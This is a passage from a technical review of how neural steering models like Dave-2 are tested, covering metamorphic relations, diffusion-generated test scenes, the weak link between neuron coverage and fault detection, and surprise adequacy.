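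Bojarski and colleagues applied this logic in their two-second rule for labelling Dave-2's shifted training images. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 20 metres in two seconds. Over that distance, an arc of radius $r$ moves it sideways by about $20^2/(2r)$ metres, so a car half a metre off centre needs a radius of about 400 metres (ignoring the need to straighten up). The correct output is then 1/400, whereas the original image's label is 0. A model that steers back this way is right, but a large enough correction would violate DeepTest's relation.

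The same picture could also come from a camera that has slipped in its mounting, in which case the car is still in the middle of its lane and should drive straight. The image alone doesn't show which has happened, so the tester has to decide what a shift represents before judging the steering answer.

Rotation raises a similar problem. DeepTest rotates the image in its own plane, as if the camera were leaning to one side, so the lane lines of a straight road may slant like those of a bend. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the correct steering answer is hard to define after a 30-degree rotation. One false positive they show is an Epoch image shifted 50 pixels in each direction.

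Later researchers have been stricter about which image changes they use. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types and kept 32. They dropped rotation, slanting and reflection because even a human might not be able to give a valid driving command from the resulting image. For segmentation, they excluded all geometric changes because the correct label of every pixel would have to move too.

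*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes their follow-up tool, which also limits how strong each change may be. Three people independently increased the strength of an effect until they could no longer tell what a driver should do, and the tool's maximum is just below the point they agreed on. This ensures that the changed image still has a correct steering answer, but that answer may differ from the original one. The tool can also apply its changes while a car drives in a simulator, where a tester can check whether the car leaves its lane without knowing the correct steering angle. For moving scenes, it overlays video of rain or snow so that the drops and flakes move naturally from frame to frame.

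### Repainting the scene around the road

Many newer tools use diffusion models instead of Photoshop filters. These models start from noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that fits a text prompt or some other condition. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists 41 studies that generate content. Of these, 14 use diffusion models and 12 use generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. In 2018, DeepRoad used a GAN to turn images of sunny roads into snowy ones.

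Diffusion models can make far more varied scenes than a fog filter, but they can also widen the road, bend it or add a junction. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of moving a simulated road to a new setting, such as a desert, a forest or night. Instruction editing changes the whole image to follow a short written command. Inpainting keeps the road pixels and repaints everything else. The third method starts with inpainting, then uses a second model to rework the whole image while following an outline of the original's edges.

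Baresi and colleagues check each generated image by using a segmentation network to mark the road in both the original and the new image. A score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the two road shapes match, and they discard any image that scores below 0.9. This check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% of the refined ones and fewer than 1% of the inpainted ones.

Baresi and colleagues also asked people whether the road had the same shape and direction in 108 pairs of images. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The paper reports that the check wrongly accepted only 3% of images, but that is 3 of all 87 pairs. Only 23 of those pairs were judged to be different, so the check wrongly accepted 13% of them. It also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs that people judged to be the same. Discarding good images only wastes time, so a strict threshold makes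 sense. The figures leave out the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, which are probably the hardest.

Matching the road shape does not guarantee that the same steering is still correct. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain because a slippery surface may call for different steering. Inpainting copies the road pixels, so it cannot test how shadows or puddles on the road affect the model.

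Baresi and colleagues then had Dave-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer transformer-based model drive through the repainted scenes in a simulator. A diffusion model needs one or two seconds per image, so they trained a faster network to imitate it, which takes 12 milliseconds. Over 108 runs, the four models left the lane or crashed 600 times, compared with 31 under the simulator's own weather and lighting. Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, inpainting 97 and inpainting with refinement 92. People had rated the instruction-edited images the least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues suggest that this lack of realism may have contributed to the models' errors. The 92 failures on refined images, which people rated the most realistic, are better evidence of problems that could occur on a real road.

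Tests of city driving must check that the altered images preserve more than the road. For InterFuser, a model that also handles traffic and signals, the images also had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in these tests, but did neither in the unaltered simulator.

Other tools check the lane lines more directly. *HG-Lane* (2026) generates bad-weather images that reuse the original lane labels. It checks whether the labels still fit by running a lane detector on the new images and comparing the detector's output with the labels. The detector scored 88.5 out of 100 on HG-Lane's images and 69.0 on those from Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. A low score can mean either that the lane has moved or that the snow has caused a detection error, so it is ambiguous in the same way as DeepTest's condition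 on average error.

Human ratings cannot replace such checks. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), 91.2% of 250 generated driving images received a median score of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and plausibility, slightly below real photographs. But even a realistic image of a left bend is a bad test image if it is labelled as a straight road.

### Rules for what the answer should be

A tester can also add something to the image that should change the answer in a known direction. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into metamorphic relations. Under one relation, the car should slow down if a red light appears as it approaches an intersection. A diffusion model paints in the red light, and a video generator turns the result into a short sequence.

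Only 41% of the generated German tests and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks, most often because the requested change was not properly visible. Liang and colleagues then showed 118 valid tests to 15 licensed drivers, whose judgement matched the tool's in 66.2% of cases. The drivers considered about a third of the violations the tool reported to be reasonable driving. That share is much higher than DeepTest's 2%, though here the judges were outsiders and the task was different. In one case, the tool reported a violation because a car had not slowed down in snow, but the drivers thought its speed was fine. In another, the tool accepted a car slowing for a red light, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers also agreed only modestly with one another, so part of the mismatch arises because people differ on what counts as reasonable driving.

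A rule can also limit the acceptable answers without specifying an exact value. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that controls both steering and acceleration. Under one rule, the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An image editor changes something that should not matter, such as the colour of that vehicle. When the editor made the vehicle green, the model broke the rule in 39.7% of the images. This is convincing evidence of a fault, since a vehicle's colour gives a driver no reason to accelerate towards it.

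The steering results are harder to interpret. Another rule says that a car in the leftmost lane, away from any intersection, must not steer left. After changes to the background, the model's steering complied in only 9.7% of images. Classifiers checked whether each rule's condition still held, and found that it did in 91.3% of the driving images. The classifiers are only 94.5% accurate, so some of the apparent mismatches may be classifier errors. However, this rule's condition does not include the curve of the road. If an edit bends the road to the left, steering left is correct but breaks the rule.

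Few of these studies test whether a broken relation predicts a crash. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) does, using a Dave-2 model and crashes recorded in the Udacity simulator. A diffusion model added snow to the images, and a large change in the Dave-2 model's output counted as a warning. There were warnings in 141 of 196 crash cases and 72 of 480 safe ones, so 66% of the warnings were correct. Ordinary driving has a larger share of safe cases, so many more of the warnings would be false there. Zhang and colleagues also assume that adding snow doesn't change the correct steering, which Baresi and colleagues doubt. Zhang and colleagues don't report measuring whether the lane kept its direction.

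### Generating a new viewpoint

Neural rendering uses recorded images to build a scene that a program can view from new positions. This is a better way to test shifts than the method of Bojarski and colleagues, who had to assume that everything below the horizon lay on flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. *DecoupleGS* (2026) applies a newer technique to the testing of end-to-end driving systems, 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in space.

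*ReinDriveGen* (2026) generates the view from a car that moves 0.1 metres sideways per frame for 40 frames, or 4 metres in total, as in a lane change. *ReinDriveGen* checks the result by measuring how well vehicles and lane boundaries overlap with their expected positions in the new view. Because the tester knows exactly how far the car has moved, they can calculate a new steering angle, as Nvidia did for Dave-2, instead of assuming that the old one still applies.

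That option isn't available when a tool generates the whole scene. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) start from random noise and adjust a diffusion model until the network under test makes a mistake. They apply this to image classification and object detection, where a person can name the correct class by looking at the image. For a steering model, a generated road image has no recorded driver's angle to compare against and no known starting position from which to calculate the correct angle.

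## Whether higher neuron coverage makes better tests

Neuron coverage helps a tester only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. DeepXplore and DeepTest do not show whether this is true, because both also produce errors by other means: DeepXplore pushes networks to disagree, and DeepTest distorts images heavily. Several groups have since measured coverage and faults separately to check whether the two rise together.

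### Attacks that also raise coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used eight networks: four digit recognisers, two classifiers of small colour photographs and two of DeepXplore's Dave-2 copies.

They started from two adversarial attacks, which are programs that generate adversarial examples. PGD increases the network's error as far as it can while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. CW, named after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to each attack that should raise coverage. The modified CW attack minimises

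$$\alpha\,L(h(x+\delta),y)+\|\delta\|_\infty+\lambda\sum_{l}\mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),U\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change to its pixels, $h$ the network and $y$ the correct answer. The first term falls as the network gets closer to making an error, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The last term measures how far the outputs in each layer $l$ are from being equal, so reducing it makes weak neurons more active. Its weight, $\lambda$, ranged from 0 to 100,000.

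A steering model has no classes, so the researchers divided the range from -25 to 25 degrees into 25 bins of 2 degrees and counted an output in the wrong bin as a fault. This oracle is crude because a shift from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees crosses a bin boundary and counts as a fault, but a larger shift from -0.9 to 0.9 does not. It is still far stricter than DeepTest's rule, which let Chauffeur be off by nearly 14 degrees.

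For each network, attack and coverage threshold, Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated the correlation between a test set's coverage and the share of its images that caused a fault. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive (above 0.7), and both came from the same digit recogniser. Thirty-three were negative. Eight had no value, including all four for the second Dave-2 copy under the CW attack, possibly because the attack's success rate never varied. The other steering results were as follows.

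| Coverage threshold | Main Dave-2 copy, CW | Main Dave-2 copy, PGD | Second copy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | -0.17 | -0.16 | -0.10 |
| 0.5 | -0.27 | -0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | -0.21 | -0.34 | -0.08 |

The relationship is clearly positive only at a threshold of 0, where the unaltered images already covered 78% of the neurons. At the higher thresholds, test sets with more coverage tended to contain fewer faults for the main copy, while the second copy showed almost no relationship.

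### A trade-off built into the experiment

The modified attacks succeed less often when they give more weight to coverage. On average, they succeeded on 65% of images when $\lambda$, the weight on coverage, was 0. The rate fell to 53% at a weight of 1, 43% at 1,000 and 35% at 100,000. Any second goal would probably lower the success rate, even one unrelated to faults. A large $\lambda$ can therefore produce both high coverage and few faults, which alone could make the correlation negative. Comparing only test sets generated with the same $\lambda$ would have removed this problem.

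The paper's abstract says that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected", but the study's design cannot establish this. In the introduction, Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless.

For Dave-2, the added term did not reliably raise coverage. At a threshold of 0.5, the main copy's coverage was on average 6% lower than on the unaltered images, and at 0.75 it was 16% lower. The term pulls all the neurons in a layer towards the same output, which probably helps weak neurons pass a low threshold but stops strong neurons from passing a high threshold. The most negative steering result, -0.45, therefore comes from a setting in which the attacks failed to raise average coverage.

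Each fault is also a successful attack, made with pixel changes calculated to mislead one particular network. A camera is unlikely to record such an image by chance, so the results are weak evidence about faults caused by, for example, a wet road or a faded lane line.

The study still gives good reason not to use coverage as a goal in itself, because a tool can raise coverage without finding more faults. The best support comes from a smaller check, in which Harel-Canada and colleagues analysed test sets generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest. DeepTest uses no attack that the coverage goal could interfere with, yet its test sets also showed no strong positive correlation between coverage and faults. Many of the driving images from the two tools had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. A steering error on a white image does not reveal a fault in the model, because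 no driver could steer by that image.

Searching for inputs that raise coverage can also make tests less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, the digit that tends to activate the most neurons. In DeepTest's steering experiments, the Epoch model's coverage rose steadily as the steering angle moved to one side, so a search on that model might similarly produce mostly turns in that direction.

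### Comparing test sets of the same size

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, avoided the trade-off by generating altered images without using coverage. They then drew random test sets of a fixed size, each with a different proportion of altered images, and checked whether coverage rose with that proportion. They also compared coverage with the proportion of images the network got wrong, and got almost the same results.

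Fixing the number of images matters because adding images of any kind can raise coverage. DeepGauge's experiment with adversarial images did not control for this. Chen and colleagues ran that control on one photograph classifier, where 5,000 ordinary images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

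Their nine networks included Dave-2 and Chauffeur. They altered the driving images by blocking random parts of the view or randomly changing the lighting. The table shows the correlation between coverage and the proportion of altered images in test sets of 1,000 images.

| Criterion | Dave-2, blocked view | Dave-2, lighting | Chauffeur, blocked view | Chauffeur, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.19 | -0.86 | 0.27 | -0.06 |
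| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.12 | -0.88 | -0.98 | -0.98 |
| k-multisection coverage | -0.03 | -0.43 | -0.99 | -0.99 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.43 | -0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.53 | -0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The results for boundary and strong activation coverage on blocked views are among the best evidence for neuron-based criteria. Both measures count outputs outside the range seen in training, which a partly blocked view may well produce. On Dave-2, however, the correlation reverses when the lighting changes, so a tester who does not know in advance which problem the model has cannot tell whether a high score indicates better tests. The values of -0.99 are an even bigger problem for these criteria, because a tester who chose images for Chauffeur by k-multisection coverage would almost always choose the unaltered ones.

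On unaltered images alone, no criterion had even a moderate correlation with errors for any of the nine networks, and no correlation exceeded 0.10 for the two steering models. This case is most like ordinary testing, but it is a weak test of the correlation. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the networks make few errors on such images, so the error rate hardly differs from one random test set to the next.

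They also tried Sun and colleagues' sign-sign coverage. On one photograph classifier, its correlation with the proportion of adversarial images was -0.54.

Other studies reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults in 210 configurations (seven criteria, six combinations of network and dataset, and five test-set sizes) and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short preliminary study, offers an explanation for the earlier successes. It found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide into targets, while natural images were very sparse there. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether coverage is high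 or low, so its success is due to the search.

A tester might also want to use coverage to choose images for retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which repeated a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, found that images that raised coverage improved a model no more than images that didn't. The replication also confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based attacks such as PGD. However, training a network on gradient-based adversarial examples did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. The two methods may therefore find different defects, so coverage-driven methods could still be useful alongside gradient-based attacks.

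### Measuring spread instead of counting neurons

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that existing criteria have little to do with test quality. They attribute this to turning continuous outputs into on/off states or intervals, and to treating neurons separately when those in a layer work together. Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage, measures how widely a layer's outputs vary across the test set.

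For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons, whose outputs are $o_1,\dots,o_m$, the calculation is

$$c_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(o_i-\mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j-\mathbb{E}[o_j])\big],\qquad \mathrm{NLC}_l=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|c_{ij}|.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test images. When $i$ and $j$ are the same neuron, $c_{ij}$ is that neuron's variance, which is large if its outputs differ a lot between images. Otherwise, $c_{ij}$ is the covariance, which is positive if the two neurons' outputs tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The network's score is the sum over all layers.

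Neurons A and B from the five-neuron example can be treated as a two-neuron layer. On the three road images, A outputs 4, 2 and 0.2, and B outputs 0, 8 and 0. Their variances are about 2.4 and 14.2, and their covariance is about -0.2. The sum includes the absolute value of the covariance twice, so the layer's score is (2.4 + 14.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or about 4.2. Most of the score comes from B's strong response to the left bend.

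The formula for NeuraL Coverage needs no settings or classes, so a tester can apply it unchanged to a steering model. Yuan and colleagues also wanted a criterion that can use training data, runs efficiently on graphics processors and does not have to be recalculated from scratch for each new image. NeuraL Coverage meets all eight of their design requirements, but they chose the requirements themselves.

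Yuan and colleagues tested NeuraL Coverage on nine networks for images and text, none of them for driving. In one experiment, they built repetitive test sets by making many slightly altered copies of 100 inputs. They argued that a good criterion should give the full, varied test set the highest score. On a network that judges film reviews, NeuraL Coverage was 1,280 for the full set of reviews, 11 for a set of altered copies of the same size, and 133 for a set of copies ten times as large. Plain neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was almost three times as high for the larger set of copies as for the full set of reviews. Yuan and colleagues also used NeuraL Coverage to guide a test generator, which found many errors that were more varied than those found with other criteria.

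### What a coverage measure should guarantee

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NeuraL Coverage is not really a coverage criterion. (Two of them, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competing criterion, but readers can check most of their objections with simple arithmetic.) They want a coverage measure to have three properties that ordinary branch coverage has.

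A test set's score $f$ should be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers it. If test set $X$ is contained in test set $Y$, then $f(X)\le f(Y)$. Variance is not monotonic. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and -10. The mean is 0 and the variance is $(100+100)/2=100$. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and -5 lowers the variance to $(100+100+25+25)/4=62.5$, but the larger set cannot be worse at finding faults because it still contains both original tests.

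**Order independence.** The same tests should give the same score in any order. Variance can fall when inputs are added, so Yuan and colleagues' tool updates the score only when a new input raises it. This makes the score depend on which tests come first. If +10 and -10 come first, the score is 100 and the tool ignores +5 and -5. If +5 and -5 come first, the score is 25 and then rises to 62.5. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest for a network trained on ImageNet, and up to 4.22% below it on smaller photographs.

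NeuraL Coverage has no upper limit because it is based on variance, which has no maximum. A branch coverage of 80% means that one branch in five remains untested, but testers can't work out from a NeuraL Coverage score of 1,280 how much is left to test. Yuan and colleagues advise testers to push the score as high as possible and to treat a stable score as a sign that they have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that this gives no clear point at which to stop.

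Neuron coverage has all three properties because it counts a fixed set of targets, and a target stays covered once a test has reached it. But it predicts faults poorly. The properties make a score easier to interpret, but they do not ensure that the targets are worth covering. A measure without them can still be useful. The original formula, without the update rule, does not depend on the order of the tests and can compare the spread of two finished test sets of equal size. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that a score like this can also guide a test generator, and call Yuan and colleagues' experiment on that question properly designed.

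The formula can also let one layer dominate the score. In the networks that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score barely reflected the other layers. One reason is that the score depends on the size of the outputs. In a ReLU network, an engineer could double all the outputs of one layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them. The network would behave exactly as before, but the score of the layer with the doubled outputs would be four times as high. In Dave-2, the last layer is a single neuron, so its contribution is the variance of the steering output.

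Adding up covariances can also give a higher score when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 4. If they vary independently, their layer scores (4 + 4)/4 = 2. If they always have identical outputs, it scores (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4, although the tests produced fewer combinations of outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest instead using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. The determinant is 16 for the independent neurons and 0 for the identical ones.

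The determinant is slower to calculate, and it is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test images or contains a neuron whose output never changes. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues say it would not solve the problems of order and stopping either.

### Which faults should a criterion be judged against?

Comparing repetitive and varied test sets assumes that the tester already knows which set is better. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that a set that looks varied to a person can lack variety for a network. They also reject a second ranking that Yuan and colleagues used, in which ordinary test images should score higher than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. These weakly altered images may lie close to the point where the answer changes, which would make them useful for catching faults after retraining.

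This was tested with 101 mutants, which are copies of a network's training program, each with a deliberate mistake built in. The tests "kill" a mutant if they can tell its behaviour from the original's. Ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the slightly altered ones killed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that altered images are generally better, but it does show that the assumed ranking does not always hold.

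This objection also applies to part of a large study of language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron-based criteria on transformer language models, a type of network that some driving systems now contain. They built repetitive test sets much as Yuan and colleagues did. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 text-classification settings, which is fairly good evidence that it can detect large differences in variety. NeuraL Coverage did worse than most of the other criteria, and the score from the version that ignores score-lowering inputs again depended on the order of the inputs.

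Ren and colleagues used a better control for errors. They compared adding texts whose changes caused the model to make a mistake with adding the same number of texts whose changes were harmless. The error-causing texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more. In models that generate text one word at a time, for example, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and 21.6 points with the harmless ones. Coverage rose mostly because the texts were new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Using coverage to guide a test generator produced slightly more adversarial texts (4.56% according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). None of the tasks involved driving or images, so these figures may not apply to a model that steers from a camera.

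Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend evaluating criteria by building a series of test sets, each containing the one before it and therefore at least as strong, and measuring how clearly the score responds. They also recommend comparing criteria on many kinds of fault, including ordinary wrong answers and mistakes in the training code or settings, instead of relying on adversarial examples. They suggest reporting coverage separately for each layer, as software tools do for each file.

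For a steering model, a suitable fault might be a bug in the training program that pairs each image with the steering angle from half a second later. The resulting network could look normal on straight roads but turn too early on bends, so a tester could check whether a criterion tends to select the images that expose the mistake. Researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real faults for such comparisons, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend using deliberately inserted faults until one exists.

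## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is to the network

Neuron-based criteria score a whole test set. Kim and colleagues, who introduced surprise coverage, also wanted a score for each image that depended on the network's training data. Their measure, surprise adequacy, compares the network's internal values on a new image with those on the training images. The more they differ, the more surprising the image is.

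The comparison uses activation traces. An activation trace lists the outputs of chosen neurons for one image. In the five-neuron example, the trace of the left bend is (2, 8, 0, 4, 2). A tester records the traces of the training images once and then measures how far the trace of each test image lies from them.

Kim and colleagues argue for measuring how unfamiliar an input is to the network. They say that counting activated neurons cannot rank single images, that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and that activation traces show which inputs are unfamiliar. They also say that some inputs are too strange to be worth testing.

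### Can neuron counts rank single images?

In k-multisection coverage, any single image that keeps all neurons within their training ranges scores $1/k$. With four sections, both straight-road images in the five-neuron example score 25%. The left bend, the most unusual image, scores only 20%, because neuron B's output is above its training maximum. It would score the same if B had output 80 instead of 8. Plain neuron coverage gives the images different scores, but Kim and colleagues point out that some images naturally activate more neurons than others, and it is not clear why that should make them better tests.

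Counts can rank images, however, if the tester measures how much each image adds to those already chosen. DeepTest's search works this way. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage among 15 methods for choosing which inputs to label. This kind of ranking changes with every choice, because once a tester has picked one foggy frame, a nearly identical frame adds nothing.

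A surprise score does not depend on the other images in the test set, so both foggy frames score equally high. A tester who takes the 100 most surprising frames from a video may end up with 100 views of the same foggy junction. Kim and colleagues are right that counts provide little information about an individual image, but someone building a test set also needs to know what each image adds to it.

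### Do unfamiliar inputs cause more mistakes?

To test the second step, Kim and colleagues took two classifiers, one for digits and one for small photographs, and sorted the test images by how surprising they were to each classifier. Accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. An extended version of the paper, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), reports the same pattern on three more image collections, including ImageNet.

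This is good evidence of a tendency in classifiers, but a network can also fail on familiar inputs. Suppose a road forks, and the drivers in the training data went left half the time and right half the time. A steering model trained to minimise squared error gets the lowest error by steering between the two roads. Its output is dangerous, yet the surprise score is low because the model has seen the fork many times.

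Finding unfamiliar inputs and finding mistakes are different tasks. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on a network's internal features were better at detecting unfamiliar images, while scores based on its confidence in its answer were better at detecting mistakes. Dave-2 outputs a steering value without probabilities, so a tester cannot simply switch to confidence-based scores.

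The evidence for whole test sets is weaker still. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, the likelihood-based version of surprise coverage rose with the number of faults in only 3 of 30 configurations. The distance-based version had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or network. Individual surprising images may still be harder to classify, but a test set also gains surprise coverage from unsurprising images, which probably reveal few faults.

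### What an activation trace can miss

Kim and colleagues assume that the traces of all neurons fully capture the network's behaviour. This is reasonable, since two images that produce identical outputs in every neuron also get the same answer. But the assumption does not imply that an unfamiliar image produces an unfamiliar trace.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that a distance score based on a network's features can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats because training had not required it to tell the two apart. The distance score had an AUC of 0.537. The AUC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is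 no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The same could happen with steering. Training on empty roads teaches a model to respond to lane edges, but not necessarily to pedestrians. If a pedestrian barely changes the trace, the image gets a low surprise score and the model steers as if the road were clear. A tester who relies on surprise scores would skip an image that reveals a serious fault.

Even if the trace contains the difference, irrelevant neurons can hide it. Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features in four networks trained on ImageNet, which raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find these combinations, and combinations that worked for one kind of image could make the score worse for another. A tester who doesn't know what the car will encounter therefore cannot choose them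 in advance.

Traces reveal many changes to an input. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained 100 copies of a digit recogniser and measured how well surprise separated ordinary test images from altered ones. The distance-based measure had an average AUC of 0.97 for adversarial images, but only 0.84 for more realistic changes, such as different contrast. For the likelihood-based measure, the figures were 0.92 and 0.78. Results on adversarial images therefore probably overstate how useful surprise would be on the road.

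*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise found that distance scores easily detect very unfamiliar inputs but do worse on slightly unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for Kim and colleagues, who want testers to avoid the strangest inputs, which are the ones these scores detect best.

### Can an input be too strange?

Kim and colleagues want test inputs that are surprising, but not overly so. Their 2023 paper explains that inputs with too little surprise are unlikely to reveal anything unexpected, while testing overly surprising ones wastes effort on inputs that are unlikely to occur in the real world. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign may well be surprising to an animal classifier, but the classifier's answer would be of little interest.

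But surprise measures distance from the training data, so a very surprising image may still be realistic. If the training images contain no snow, a snowy road may be extremely surprising, and a tester who discards the most surprising images could discard all the snowy ones. Waymo simulates an elephant on the road because a car would have to deal with one, however rare. Surprise can also be high for trivial reasons. Some of the altered Dave-2 images were barely distorted but scored high because they had a brownish tinge, a colour that was rare in the training set according to the 2023 paper.

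An upper limit on surprise is therefore a poor test of whether an unusual image is relevant. To judge that, the tester needs a separate description of the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive.

### Likelihood-based surprise

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is high if few training images have traces near that of the new image. The tester calculates it as follows:

1. Choose a layer and record its trace for every training image.
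2. Drop neurons whose output hardly varies across the training images. Kim and colleagues drop those with a variance below 0.00001.
3. Place a small bell curve on each training trace. The average height of all these curves at any point is the estimated density there. This method is called kernel density estimation.
4. Find the density at the new image's trace and take its negative logarithm.

With $D$ for the training set and $a(x)$ for the trace of image $x$, the formulas are

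$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_i\in D}K_H\big(a(x)-a(x_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log \hat f(x).$$

$K_H$ is the bell curve, and $H$, the bandwidth, sets its width.

Suppose a single neuron output 1, 2 and 3 on three training images, and the curves have a standard deviation of 1. An output of 2 on a new image then has a density of 0.294 and a surprise of 1.22, while an output of 6 has a density of only 0.0015 and a surprise of 6.49. Each tenfold drop in density adds about 2.3 to the surprise.

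The bandwidth, which is the width of the curves, strongly affects the surprise scores. If the curves are very narrow, almost every new image falls into a gap between training traces and looks surprising, while very wide curves blur together and hide differences. Kim and colleagues set the width with Scott's rule, a standard formula, and Weiss and colleagues found that such rules gave good results on their digit recogniser.

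LSA can also be negative, because a density can be greater than 1 where traces are close together. If a neuron's training outputs are all almost identical and the curve's standard deviation is 0.01, the density at the centre is about 40 and the LSA is -3.7. LSA values can be meaningfully compared only if they come from the same network and layer.

For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare the new image only with training images that the network assigns to the same class. A lorry that the network labels as a car may look unusual compared with the cars, even if it doesn't compared with the whole training set. A steering model has no classes, so the new image has to be compared with every training image.

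### Distance-based surprise and why it needs classes

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses individual training traces instead of a density. The tester first finds $x_a$, the training image with the nearest trace among those that the network assigns to the same class as the new image. Starting from $x_a$, the tester then finds $x_b$, the training image with the nearest trace in any other class. The score is the ratio of the two distances:

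$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\|a(x)-a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a)-a(x_b)\|}.$$

Suppose a network labels a test image as a car. The nearest car trace is 3 units away, and that trace is 6 units from the nearest lorry trace, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. For another image labelled as a car, the nearest car trace is also 3 units away, but that trace is only 2 units from the nearest lorry trace, so the score is 3/2, or 1.5. The images are equally far from familiar cars, but the second is in a region where cars and lorries are hard to separate.

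Kim and colleagues intend DSA to be higher near a class boundary, because they consider inputs there to be more valuable tests. The score therefore mixes unfamiliarity with ambiguity. Classifiers often make mistakes near boundaries, so a high DSA may predict errors even on images that closely resemble the training data.

Steering angles have no such boundaries, so the second distance is undefined. A tester could divide the angles into 2-degree bins, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did to count faults, but two consecutive frames on either side of a bin boundary would then belong to different classes even though their traces are almost identical. The second distance would be close to zero, so the ratio could be very large for an ordinary new frame nearby.

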